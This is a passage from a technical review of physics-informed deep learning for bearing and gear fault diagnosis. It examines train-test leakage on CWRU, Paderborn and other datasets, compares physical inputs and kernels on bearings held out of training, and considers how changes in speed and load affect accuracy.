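The networks with the fewest constraints have the largest reported gains, and the logic-based network has a reported loss. Part of this difference comes from the choice of baselines. Chen compared the joint network with its own plain backbones, one of which, the MLP, stayed below 85% accuracy even without noise. Tian and colleagues compared the logic-based network with the best results they found in other papers. They would also have reported a gain if their MFPT comparison had included only the weaker methods, such as a small network that receives counts of how often the signal crosses zero.

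Selective publication could hide losses as well. If a constraint really lowers accuracy by one point, and chance differences between experiments have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about a quarter of experiments would still show a gain. If researchers published only those, the average published result would be a gain of 0.9 points. Similarly, a researcher who tests five variants with that same true loss and reports only the best can expect an apparent gain of about 0.7 points. Most differences between strong networks in these papers are no larger than that.

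A loss of accuracy may be easier to publish when a paper's main selling point is interpretability. Tian and colleagues admit that their network "currently does not match the accuracy and efficiency of other deep learning models", but in their conclusion they describe it as better than other methods in both accuracy and interpretability.

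## Are the published accuracy comparisons sound?

Most of the comparisons in the previous two sections are sound tests on familiar bearings but poor evidence about new ones. Researchers usually took training and test windows from the same bearings, and often from the same recordings, so a network could score close to 100% by recognising each bearing. When Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test set, average AUROC on raw CWRU signals was 100% for familiar bearings and 63% for new ones. An error of that size can hide the difference of a few points usually found between constrained and unconstrained networks, and it may not affect both equally.

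### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

A recording reflects the particular setup it came from, including the clearances inside the bearing, the bearing's fit in the housing, the exact position of the sensor and the background noise. Suppose only one bearing in the training data has inner-ring damage, and it rings at 3.1 kHz. A network can learn that 3.1 kHz means inner-ring damage. It will then classify every window from that bearing correctly but misclassify another bearing with the same damage that rings at 2.7 kHz.

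The standard CWRU task has one healthy class and nine fault classes, one for each combination of three fault types and three damage sizes. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) point out in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that the data contain only one bearing configuration for each fault condition. A network can therefore identify the class by recognising the bearing, and the data cannot be split to keep the test bearings out of training. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) still uses this task, at a single load. The Paderborn task in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues has the same problem, because its 13 classes contain only 13 damaged bearings.

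Zhao and colleagues also tested whether networks can tell apart bearings with the same fault. They used three pairs of artificially damaged Paderborn bearings. The bearings in each pair had damage on the same ring, made by the same method and to the same severity grade, and ran under the same operating condition. Networks trained on 200 windows from each bearing could tell the two apart with high accuracy on 50 further windows from each. This shows that the bearings differ in ways networks can easily learn, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on fault labels relies on those differences. Some of the differences may also come from the damage itself, because two engraved defects are never identical.

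Leakage is most direct when windows from one continuous recording are in both the training and test data. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of windows to training, each of a test window's two neighbours has an 80% chance of being in the training data, so about 96% of test windows adjoin a training window. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) also overlaps neighbouring CWRU windows by half, so if the sampling within each class was random, about 96% of its test windows share at least half their readings with the training data.

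Zhao and colleagues recommend training on the first 80% of each recording and testing on the rest. With their short windows, this lowered accuracy slightly on CWRU and sharply on Paderborn compared with a random split. It prevents overlap between the training and test data, but both still come from the same recordings.

Bearing-level leakage can occur even when each recording is used only for training or only for testing, because one bearing can supply several recordings. The Paderborn collection has 20 repeated measurements of each bearing under each operating condition, and some researchers train on some repetitions and test on others. Splitting the data by operating condition has the same weakness if the features that identify a bearing persist when the speed or load changes.

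### One trained network, several test sets

Hendriks and colleagues (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, compared a split by load with a split by damage size. Each damage size comes from different bearings, so splitting by size keeps the damaged bearings in the training data out of the test data. Rosa and colleagues report that the accuracy of state-of-the-art convolutional networks fell from 95% with the split by load to 53% with the split by size. The task had seven classes (healthy, plus three fault types at either end of the motor), so guessing would give about 14%. Abburi and colleagues (2023) found a smaller fall with a simple statistical classifier, from 85.8% with a random split to 69.5% when they separated the damaged bearings. Both studies still had leakage in the healthy class, because CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings.

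Leakage may not explain the whole fall in accuracy in the Hendriks experiment. Splitting the data by damage size instead of load also reduces the damaged bearings used for training from all of them to a third, and it tests the network on damage sizes absent from its training data.

Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and scored it on several test sets, which removed the difference in training data. They used WDCNN, a convolutional network with wide first-layer kernels, with the same untuned settings throughout. They trained separate versions on the raw signal, its spectrum and its envelope spectrum.

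On CWRU, each network trained on three recordings, one per fault type, all with the same load and damage size. The leaky test used the same three bearings at other loads, and the valid test used bearings with other damage sizes. On Paderborn, each network trained on three of the four operating conditions, and the leaky test used the fourth. On Ottawa, where load and speed never vary, the leaky test included recordings of severely damaged bearings whose healthy and mildly damaged stages were in the training data. For each dataset, Vieira and colleagues also held out the end of each training recording for a further test. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

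| Dataset and input | New bearings | Familiar bearings, new condition or severity | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, raw signal | 63.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CWRU, spectrum | 64.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CWRU, envelope spectrum | 63.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn, raw signal | 54.3 | 86.9 | 98.6 |
| Paderborn, spectrum | 61.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Paderborn, envelope spectrum | 77.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
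| Ottawa, raw signal | 87.3 | 90.2 | 99.9 |
| Ottawa, spectrum | 90.2 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Ottawa, envelope spectrum | 87.3 | 93.8 | 99.9 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the Paderborn networks given raw signals learned almost nothing that carried over to new bearings. But they scored 87% on the training bearings under a new operating condition, and 98.6% on repeated measurements of those bearings under the training conditions (not shown in the table). The 98.6% is no lower than their score on later parts of the training recordings.

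The new bearings in the CWRU comparison also had new damage sizes, which may account for some of the gap. But Vieira and colleagues examined one of these networks and found signs that it had memorised individual bearings. The features with the most weight in its decisions responded almost identically to the same bearing at every load, but inconsistently to other bearings with the same fault. The network had a perfect score on familiar bearings, but on new ones it scored 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-ring faults.

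Leakage raised the scores less on Ottawa, probably for two reasons. Only about a third of the recordings in the leaky Ottawa test came from bearings also used in training, because Vieira and colleagues replaced just the severe faults. Every Ottawa bearing also appears in both healthy and damaged states, so recognising a bearing narrows down the fault type but doesn't show whether it is damaged.

Networks may be able to do better on new Paderborn bearings than these scores suggest. Lessmeier and colleagues' original dataset paper reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict bearing-wise split, and a few later papers also report strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. It is therefore unclear how well the best method can do, but the disagreement doesn't explain why the same trained network does so much better on familiar bearings.

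### How leakage can reverse a ranking

If leakage added the same number of points to every score, comparisons between networks would survive it. There are good reasons to expect otherwise. Suppose a network recognises the bearing in a share $q$ of test windows and gets all of those right. In the others, it has to rely on the fault itself and is right with probability $a$, which is also its accuracy on new bearings. Its score on the leaky test is

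$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

If an unconstrained network has $q = 0.95$ and $a = 0.60$, and a constrained one has $q = 0.85$ and $a = 0.70$, their leaky scores are 98.0% and 95.5%. The constraint then seems to lower accuracy by 2.5 points, although it raises accuracy on new bearings by 10 points. Leakage can also hide a real loss. If both networks recognise 95% of the windows, a constraint that lowers $a$ by 10 points lowers the leaky score by only half a point.

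A simulation by Vieira and colleagues produces such a reversal. They simulated 24 healthy and 24 damaged bearings, with 40 samples per bearing and 51 features per sample. Three features indicate damage, averaging 1.5 for damaged bearings and 0 for healthy ones. Each of the other 48 features identifies a different bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for all the others. Every feature also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

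On a new bearing, only the three damage features are of any use. The best rule averages them and reports damage if the result is above 0.75. The average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the highest possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75}{1/\sqrt{3}}\right) = \Phi(1.30) = 90.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A score above that must come from recognising bearings or from luck.

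Vieira and colleagues compared logistic regression, which gives every feature its own weight, with a decision tree limited to three successive yes-or-no questions. On familiar bearings, logistic regression scored higher than the tree and exceeded the 90.3% limit. On new bearings, the tree was better whenever training included four or more bearings.

The reversal happens because logistic regression can store a weight for every training bearing, while the tree can single out only a few with three questions. When there are many training bearings, the tree has to use the damage features. A simplified linear classifier, which weights each feature by the difference between its averages in the two classes, shows how large the effect can be. With $m$ training bearings per class, its approximate accuracy is

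$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.375 + 64/m}{\sqrt{6.75 + 128/m}}\right) \text{ on familiar bearings}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.375}{\sqrt{6.75 + 128/m}}\right) \text{ on new ones}.$$

The $64/m$ term is the benefit of recognising the bearing. On a new bearing that benefit disappears, but the $128/m$ noise from the memorised features remains.

| Training bearings | Familiar bearings | New bearings |
|---|---|---|
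| 2 | 100% | 61% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 71% |
| 24 | 98% | 79% |

Training on more bearings lowers the leaky score slightly and raises the valid one a lot, as Vieira and colleagues also found. But they designed the simulation to make memorising easy, and a shallow tree is a very different constraint from a wavelet kernel.

Their Paderborn results show a similar reversal with real signals. The envelope spectrum, a constrained input in the sense used in the opening section, beat the ordinary spectrum by almost 16 points on new bearings. It was 4.5 points behind on familiar bearings under a new operating condition, and the two were level on repeated measurements. A researcher who had tested only the new operating condition would have concluded that the physical input lowers performance. The 4.5-point deficit could be chance, since results varied widely across the 20 splits, but the 16-point lead is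 harder to attribute to chance.

Physical kernels in the first layer may not reduce memorisation in the same way, because the backbone behind them is unconstrained and can still learn to recognise individual bearings. Ravanelli and Bengio built SincNet to identify individual speakers. The ringing that a Laplace wavelet matches also depends partly on the structure around the bearing. Some of the gains from these kernels on leaky splits could therefore come from recognising the bearing.

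### How common is leakage?

Vieira and colleagues checked how 18 papers from 2025 split their data. They randomly picked ten from the journal *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, all of which trained and tested on a single dataset, and added eight from elsewhere. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, most often load, and one did not describe its split. Sixteen reported results of 98% or higher, including five that reported 100%.

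The sample is small and only partly random, but larger reviews cited by Vieira and colleagues found the same problem. One review of research from 2008 to 2020 classed 40 of 41 CWRU studies as open to this kind of bias. Another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

The effect can be even larger than in the Hendriks experiment. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that changing only how the data were split moved accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The data were NASA recordings of bearings run until they failed, and part of the effect may be specific to how that dataset assigns labels.

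Sound designs are possible with existing data. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026) tests an adaptive signal-processing front end on 15 Paderborn bearings: five healthy, five with outer-ring damage and five with inner-ring damage. Each of five rounds uses three bearings per class for training, one for development and one for the final test, which also uses an operating condition held out from training. The researchers fixed this protocol before extracting any features, so they could not choose a split that favoured their method.

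### Other reasons for a difference in score

Even with a valid split, a difference in accuracy between two networks may have little to do with the constraint. Weak baselines are the most common problem in the kernel studies. Li and colleagues deliberately used a shallow backbone to isolate the effect of their wavelet layer. The backbone's second layer condenses 100 traces into six, so the later layers can do little to make up for a poor first layer. Zhuang and colleagues reported 89% accuracy for a small unconstrained network on the Southeast University gear data, but five years earlier Zhao and colleagues had reached 100% with standard networks on a 20-class task from the same source. The tasks and inputs differ, but the unconstrained network was clearly far from the best available.

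Tuning and stopping rules can also favour one side. Chen and colleagues gave every network in their main CWRU experiment the same learning rate and 50 passes through the data. In a separate run of 80 passes, TFN learned fastest and the plain backbone did worst. Accuracy at a fixed stopping point therefore depends on how fast a network learns as well as the accuracy it can eventually reach. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reporting the highest accuracy a network reached at any point in training, because this uses the test data to choose the result.

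A longer kernel can improve accuracy whatever its shape. To separate two frequencies, a kernel needs a length of roughly the sampling rate divided by the difference between them. At 48,000 readings per second, the 15-reading kernels at the start of the backbone used by Chen and colleagues can separate frequencies about 3,200 Hz apart. In the simplest TFN layer with 128 kernels, each kernel spans 255 readings and can separate frequencies about 190 Hz apart. In TFN's Morlet version, the kernels span 2,541 readings, more than the window's 1,024. The paper doesn't give the kernel length of the free control layer, so part of TFN's lead over that control could come from kernel length. On the flywheel bearing, the control with free kernels also showed that about half of TFN's gain came from having an extra layer.

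Repeated training runs make results look more precise than they are if every run uses the same bearings. The 13,083 bearing windows in the test by Li and colleagues came from only seven recordings, so treating the windows as independent would understate the standard error, giving about a quarter of a point at 90% accuracy. When Vieira and colleagues varied which Paderborn bearings were in the test set, AUROC on new bearings had a standard deviation of 9 to 18 points.

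Scores near 100% are a problem on several datasets besides CWRU. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, standard networks exceeded 95% accuracy on six of seven datasets and reached 100% on three.

The main studies are exposed to these problems in different ways:

| Study | Link between training and test data | Other doubts about the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, WaveletKernelNet | Random windows from the same recordings | Shallow backbone; some free networks probably failed to train |
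| Chen and colleagues, TFN | Windows from the same recordings | Kernel length, fixed training time, scores near 100% on two of three datasets |
| Zhuang and colleagues, wavelet kernels | Random windows | Weak free network; the same settings for every network |
| Tian and colleagues, temporal logic | Windows from one load and speed on CWRU | Rivals' scores apparently taken from other papers |
| Chen's thesis, joint network | Overlapping windows, probably split at random | Joint network has two feature extractors and an extra input |

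### The best defence of the kernel studies

The kernel studies can still show whether constrained kernels limit how well a network fits familiar recordings. In each comparison, the constrained and free networks used the same training and test split, so both could benefit from the same leakage. Testing on familiar recordings comes close to measuring how well a network fits its training data. If a network with wavelet kernels does as well on this test as a free network, the wavelets have not removed anything it needs to tell those recordings apart. In the terms of the theory section, this is evidence of low approximation error, but we can infer little from it about estimation error on new bearings.

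Some of the controls were also good. Li and colleagues matched the number and length of the kernels and the size of the layer's output, and they used windows that did not overlap. Their free network averaged 90% on the bearing data, which left room for differences to show. Chen and colleagues included a free extra layer, trained the rival designs themselves and repeated each experiment ten times. Leakage alone doesn't explain why Laplace kernels beat sine kernels by 13 points on the same bearing data, because it was equally available to both.

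But the window length in the WaveletKernelNet study makes it hard to know what the kernels detected. Each window covers only a fifth of a shaft revolution, so the network could not measure how often impacts recur, as with the short Paderborn windows in the opening section. It had to rely on the shape of the ringing or on background vibration, both of which can identify an individual bearing as well as a fault.

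The studies also reflect the data and practices of their time. Tianfu Li and Zhibin Zhao, the first two names on the WaveletKernelNet paper, later led the benchmark study, where they called random splits dangerous. Such splits can be a problem even for a monitor that only needs to work on one machine's bearings. A bearing in service starts healthy and becomes damaged later, so a network that has learned to link the bearing itself to the label "healthy" may keep giving that label after the damage begins.

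## On bearings never seen in training, does built-in physics help?

Physical inputs and features considerably raise scores on new bearings in the CWRU and Paderborn datasets, but not consistently in HUST and not at all in Ottawa. The best evidence comes from Vieira and colleagues, who compared several models on all four datasets with bearing-wise splits, which keep every test bearing out of training. No one seems to have tested physical kernels such as wavelets in a comparable way on vibration data, so their gains on bearings seen in training remain unconfirmed on new ones.

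### Five models on four datasets

Vieira and colleagues trained WDCNN, the convolutional network from their leakage experiments, on raw vibration, on its spectrum and on its envelope spectrum. They also trained two older kinds of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine (which separates classes with a curved boundary), on hand-crafted features, which are quantities an engineer defines in advance. Five of these, including kurtosis (which is high when a signal has a few sharp spikes), describe the signal's strength and shape. The rest are the heights of the envelope spectrum at each fault frequency and its multiples, up to the fifth.

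The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC, in per cent, over 100 splits. The second column gives the number of damaged examples in training. Each Ottawa bearing counts twice because it has two severities of damage.

| Dataset | Damaged examples | Network, raw signal | Network, spectrum | Network, envelope spectrum | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
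| Paderborn | 7 | 55.1 ± 19.5 | 63.9 ± 16.1 | 79.6 ± 13.1 | 69.8 ± 15.7 | 64.4 ± 15.8 |
| CWRU | 12 | 63.2 ± 10.2 | 70.9 ± 9.0 | 74.5 ± 9.4 | 85.1 ± 8.9 | 81.1 ± 6.8 |
| HUST | 12 | 76.9 ± 5.3 | 69.4 ± 6.7 | 74.3 ± 4.6 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 74.6 ± 6.0 |
| Ottawa | 24 | 90.7 ± 5.4 | 93.1 ± 4.3 | 89.9 ± 6.1 | 85.6 ± 4.7 | 81.3 ± 8.6 |

The standard deviations reflect how much a score varies with the bearings chosen for training and testing. On Paderborn, the raw-signal network probably did worse than guessing on many splits. The 100 splits reuse the same few bearings (17 on Paderborn), so gaps of two or three points could easily be chance.

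Even the best models would be hard to use in a factory because they raise so many false alarms. If an operator sets the threshold to catch 90% of outer-ring damage on Paderborn, the envelope-spectrum network also raises an outer-ring alarm on 60% of the windows that have no such damage. For inner-ring damage, the rate is 24%. The forest on CWRU has false alarm rates of 27 to 42%, depending on the fault. On Ottawa, the plain-spectrum network has rates of 7 to 9% for ring and ball faults but 46% for cage faults.

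### Changing only the input

Replacing raw vibration with the envelope spectrum isolates the effect of a physics-based input, because the network's design stays the same. The change raised AUROC by 24 points on Paderborn and 11 on CWRU. It lowered AUROC by 2.5 points on HUST and by less than one on Ottawa, which may be chance.

The Paderborn data suit the envelope spectrum. All the bearings are of one type, so the same fault produces peaks at the same multiples of the shaft speed in every bearing, but the pitch of the ringing can vary from one bearing to the next. The envelope spectrum removes that pitch and keeps the rate of the blows. The plain spectrum, which retains the pitch, gave only 9 of the 24 points.

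On HUST, the plain spectrum scored 7 points below the raw signal, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues had found without bearing-wise splits.

How much an input helps also depends on the network. Vieira and colleagues chose WDCNN after comparing five architectures on five Ottawa splits. Switching from raw signals to spectra raised a one-dimensional ResNet's score by almost 12 points but lowered two other networks' scores by 4 to 5 points. A result for one network and one input is therefore weak evidence about physical inputs in general.

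Rosa and colleagues had earlier tested another physical input on CWRU, the power cepstrum, which is the spectrum of a spectrum's logarithm. It turns a row of evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum into a single peak. A fault that produces peaks every 105 Hz shows up at 9.5 milliseconds, the time between blows. WDCNN averaged 89.7% on the cepstrum, 82.7% on the spectrum and 79.4% on the raw signal. The comparison with the spectrum is fairer, because both inputs used windows of 4,096 readings, while the raw-signal windows had 2,048.

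In the same experiments, ResNet18, an image network pretrained on photographs, reached 91.1% on spectrograms (images of how the spectrum changes over time). It has 11.7 million weights and no structure specific to bearings. The cepstrum therefore raised a network with about 41,000 weights to nearly the same accuracy as a far larger unconstrained one, much as wavelet kernels had compensated for weak backbones on bearings seen in training.

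These scores are not comparable with those in the table. Rosa and colleagues kept the damaged bearings in training and test separate, but each CWRU recording of a damaged bearing also includes a signal from the other end of the motor, where the sensor sits next to a healthy bearing. The same two healthy bearings therefore appeared in both training and test. Vieira and colleagues removed this leakage by training on the healthy bearing from one end of the motor and testing on the healthy bearing from the other end. They also used different loads and window lengths. With these changes, the same network design scored 16 points lower on raw signals, which is more than most of the differences between models.

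### Why did the forest do best on CWRU?

On CWRU, the forest scored 22 points more than the raw-signal network and 11 more than the same network on envelope spectra. The forest's lead is weaker evidence for physical structure than the comparison of inputs, because the forest is a different classifier and its features require the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry, which the network doesn't receive.

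Bearing geometry could matter a lot on CWRU, because the two ends of the motor have different types of bearing. At 1,750 revolutions per minute, outer-ring damage causes impacts at about 105 Hz at the drive end and 89 Hz at the fan end. The forest's features come from the correct frequency for each end, while the network has to learn both patterns without any indication of which bearing a spectrum belongs to. Rescaling the frequency axis to multiples of each bearing's fault frequencies would give the network similar information, but Vieira and colleagues did not try this.

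Geometry may also have helped the forest on HUST, which has five bearing sizes. But two sizes with the same number of balls and similar proportions would have almost the same fault frequencies at the same speed.

The support vector machine used the same features as the forest, so comparing the two shows roughly how much the classifier matters. It scored 4 to 6 points lower than the forest on every dataset. On CWRU it still beat all three versions of the network, so much of the forest's lead there must come from the features or the extra information. On HUST it scored below the raw-signal network, so the forest's lead of less than 4 points there depended on the choice of classifier.

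It is also unclear which features helped. Rosa and colleagues cite an analysis of CWRU by Smith and Randall, who found that relatively few recordings showed the classic signs of their fault and that many showed signs of mechanical looseness. Heights at fault frequencies are of limited use in such recordings, and general measures such as kurtosis may have contributed more. Finding out would require training the forest on each group of features separately.

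Tuning may also have affected the ranking. Vieira and colleagues used the Ottawa dataset to choose the network's architecture and the artificial variation added to its training data, then kept both unchanged for the other datasets. This favours the network on Ottawa, where it beat the forest. They also tried 250 combinations of settings for each older classifier, compared with 60 in the network's grid.

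On Paderborn the order reversed, and the envelope-spectrum network beat the forest, which has the stricter physical constraint, by almost 10 points. The forest's features leave out the side peaks around each fault frequency and everything between that frequency's multiples, and the network may have found useful information there.

### The number and variety of training bearings

The raw-signal network scored 55% when trained on seven examples of damaged bearings, 63% and 77% with twelve, and 91% with 24. Physical inputs helped most where this network did worst. This fits the theory that constraints are most useful when there are few independent examples. HUST is an exception, because it had as many damaged bearings as CWRU but the envelope spectrum gave no gain there.

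Ottawa also has an advantage besides the number of examples, because its bearings appear both healthy and damaged, which makes memorising them less useful.

Experiments on a single dataset give clearer evidence that the number of bearings matters more than the number of readings. Rosa and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CWRU, where it reached 91.1% with full recordings from 12 damaged bearings. They also halved the training data in two ways. Using only the first half of each recording lowered the score to 90.4%, while using full recordings from six bearings lowered it to 79.8%.

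The variety of faults in training also mattered. In another experiment, Rosa and colleagues kept the number of damaged training bearings at 12 but put every fault of one size in the test set, and the average fell to 84.4%.

Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings on all four datasets. On Ottawa, they trained the network on one, two, three or four bearings per fault type and adjusted the number of passes through the data so that it always processed about 21,600 examples. Average scores rose with the number of training bearings, though the test set shrank. The trend was the same for the envelope-spectrum network on Paderborn and for the forest on CWRU and HUST, so models with physical features still need varied training data.

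None of these experiments compares physical and raw inputs at each number of bearings, so they cannot show whether the advantage of physics shrinks as bearings are added. The leakage experiments on CWRU suggest that the relation is not simple, because with just three training bearings the network did hardly better on envelope spectra than on raw signals. Vieira and colleagues warn against comparing those experiments directly with the results in the table, because the training sets and settings differ. But the small gain makes sense, since a network trained on one example of each fault cannot distinguish peaks in the envelope spectrum caused by the fault from those peculiar to that bearing.

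### Giving more weight to the fault frequencies

A designer can supply that missing information by building the fault frequencies into the network. Lu, Nemani and colleagues, in *A Physics-Informed Feature Weighting Method for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2023), start from an envelope spectrum whose frequency axis counts multiples of the shaft speed, called orders. Their first layer multiplies the value at each order $l$ by a weight that rises near a fault's characteristic order $l_m$ and its multiples:

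$$W_m(l) = 1 + \sum_{n} a_n \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l - n\,l_m)^2}{2\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

Training adjusts the height $a_n$ and width $\sigma_n$ of each bump, while the bearing's geometry fixes its position. For outer-ring damage in the Paderborn bearings, the bumps would be at orders 3.05, 6.10 and so on. The layer computes one weighted spectrum for the outer ring, one for the inner ring and one for the shaft speed, and adds all three to the original. A value far from every bump is therefore multiplied by 4. If a bump has a height of 2, the value at its centre is multiplied by 6, which is 50% more.

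This is a mild constraint, because the layer discards nothing from the spectrum and has only 12 of the network's about 17,400 parameters. It may still help, because an ordinary convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every frequency and cannot single out order 3.05, so later layers have to learn from the data which orders matter.

Lu and colleagues tested the layer on new bearings from an agricultural machine, with shaft speeds between 21 and 54 revolutions per second. The task was to classify bearings as healthy, lightly damaged or heavily damaged. They trained on seven bearings and tested on 11 others, divided into five sets. The first three sets had one bearing of each class, and the last two had one healthy bearing each. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

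| Test set | Random forest | Plain network | Network with weighting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 2 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The weighting layer raised accuracy on four of the five sets, by 0.7 points on average across all five. The plain network also received envelope spectra, so this difference measures only the effect of emphasising the fault frequencies. With at most three bearings in a test set, a single unusual bearing could produce or hide a difference of this size. The random forest did worst on all five sets, although its input came from narrow bands around the fault frequencies. Its success on CWRU therefore does not hold in general.

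Lu and colleagues also list results for an earlier network that received only those narrow bands and had a physical penalty in its training loss. It beat the plain network on four sets but scored 1.7 points lower on the second set, where the network with the weighting layer scored only 0.3 points lower than the plain one. This suggests that emphasising the expected frequencies is safer than discarding the others, although the penalty could also explain some of the difference.

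The layer had a larger effect in noise, but Lu and colleagues measured this on a laboratory simulator with one bearing per class, so the training and test data came from the same bearings. When they added noise 4 decibels below the signal to the test data, accuracy was 94.8% with the layer and 86.9% without it. The plain network mistook 270 of 570 healthy samples for outer-ring damage, while the weighted network mistook about three. However, the weighted network missed 104 of 570 samples with outer-ring damage, compared with 18 for the plain one. Anyone who considers a missed fault much worse than a false alarm might prefer the plain network in this test.

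### Wavelet layers and new bearings

No published study appears to have tested WaveletKernelNet, TFN or the SincNet layers used in the vibration studies on bearings held out of training. The bearing data that Li and colleagues used for WaveletKernelNet could not support such a test, because they contain only one recording for each of the seven classes.

The nearest substitute is an experiment with electrical signals. *Wavelet Networks* (2020) describes a network that learns each kernel's shape freely but applies it at several widths, so it can recognise a pattern even when stretched in time. The data were 15-second recordings of the current and voltage of induction motors with healthy or faulty bearings. No motor appeared in both the 137 training recordings and the 109 test recordings, which is at least as strict as a bearing-wise split. The wavelet network beat an ordinary convolutional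 network with a similar number of layers and parameters. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a thesis that includes the same experiment, adds that encouraging wavelet-like kernels consistently improved accuracy.

This is encouraging, but the kernels don't follow a formula from signal processing, so an engineer couldn't read them as easily as a Laplace wavelet. The task was also limited to separating healthy from faulty bearings, and a single test recording changes the score by almost a percentage point.

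Recent work on vibration has mostly put physics outside the network's structure. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss when the network predicts a ring fault but the envelope spectrum's amplitude at the matching frequency is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the amplitude is 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. As written, the penalty depends only on the data and the predicted class, so a small change in the weights almost never alters it. It would therefore have no effect on gradient-based training unless the program also multiplies it by the predicted probability. The experiments split overlapping windows of the Paderborn data in proportions such as 80 to 20, which does not by itself ensure that the test bearings are absent from training.

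*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* has the same limitation. It divides almost 150,000 Paderborn windows into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of classes, although the collection has only 32 bearings. *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* uses a much stricter protocol that counts 15 test units per operating condition, one for each bearing, instead of 120 windows. Classifying one more bearing correctly then raises accuracy by 6.7 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

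A fair test of wavelet kernels would be easy to set up. Vieira and colleagues have published their code, and WDCNN starts with a single layer of wide kernels that a researcher could replace with wavelets of the same length. A Laplace wavelet responds to the frequency of the ringing, which the envelope spectrum removes, so the success of the envelope spectrum is not a reason to expect wavelets to do well. TFN may be better suited to new bearings because its output is closer to an envelope, although it still shows which frequency band the ringing is in.

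## What happens when speed and load change?

Changing a machine's speed usually lowers a diagnostic network's accuracy more than changing its load, because speed shifts the frequencies that identify a fault. Built-in structure should help if it follows the shaft speed, but there is no general reason to expect other kinds of structure to help. A convolutional network with a prototype layer scored almost 4 points higher than a plain one under familiar conditions, but almost 11 points lower under new ones. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two networks may have differed in other ways and every speed in the tests also appeared in training.

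None of the studies below that change speed or load reports using separate bearings, gears or rotors for training and testing. All their scores may therefore be higher because the networks recognised parts from training.

### Which frequencies move?

The rate of impacts from a damaged bearing and the meshing frequency of a gear (its number of teeth times its turns per second) both rise in proportion to shaft speed. The ringing after each bearing impact keeps almost the same pitch, because the pitch depends on the machine's structure.

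Chen, Dong and Peng (2024), in *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-Matching*, tested a bevel gearbox with a 21-tooth driving gear at 1,800 and 2,400 rpm. The table shows how the change in speed affects the gearbox's vibration, with a resonance at 3,000 Hz added for illustration.

| Part of the signal | At 1,800 rev/min | At 2,400 rev/min | In multiples of shaft speed |
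|---|---|---|---|
| Meshing frequency | 630 Hz | 840 Hz | 21 at both speeds |
| Its second multiple | 1,260 Hz | 1,680 Hz | 42 at both speeds |
| Spacing of side peaks from one damaged tooth | 30 Hz | 40 Hz | 1 at both speeds |
| Resonance | 3,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz | 100, then 75 |

A filter fixed in hertz should transfer to a new speed if it responds to a resonance. If it responds to a meshing frequency, it transfers only if the change in speed shifts that frequency by less than the width of the filter's band. A filter can also respond to different multiples of the meshing frequency at the two speeds. In this gearbox, a filter at 2,520 Hz would pick up the fourth multiple at the lower speed and the third at the higher one.

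The CWRU data can hardly test any of this, because their loads change the shaft speed by only about 4%. Outer-ring damage at the drive end produces about 107 blows a second at the lightest load and 103 at the heaviest. A window of 1,024 readings, taken at 12,000 per second, can only separate frequencies about 12 Hz apart, so it cannot show this shift of about 4 Hz. Even a speed-dependent component at 3,000 Hz would move by only about 110 Hz, less than the 190 Hz that the simplest TFN filters can resolve. By contrast, the bevel gearbox's meshing frequency moves by 210 Hz, and its second multiple by 420 Hz.

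SincNet, WaveletKernelNet and TFN all keep the filter frequencies they learned in training. In Chen's thesis, TFN's filters settled on multiples of a gearbox's meshing frequency, but the rig ran at only one speed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a change in speed moves those multiples away from the filters.

### Speed against load

*Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* tests a plain convolutional network on the Paderborn data. The network was trained on vibration and motor current recorded at 1,500 revolutions per minute, a torque of 0.7 Nm and a radial force of 1,000 N, then tested with one of these three settings changed at a time. Its accuracy was 90% when the torque changed, 76% when the force changed and 40% when the speed changed. For comparison, always answering "outer-ring fault" would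 be right for about 41% of the windows in the study.

Each window lasted 0.16 seconds, long enough to hold about twelve blows from an outer-ring fault, so this network could have learned how often blows occur. If it did, that would explain some of its errors, because inner-ring damage at 900 revolutions per minute produces blows at almost the same rate as outer-ring damage at 1,500.

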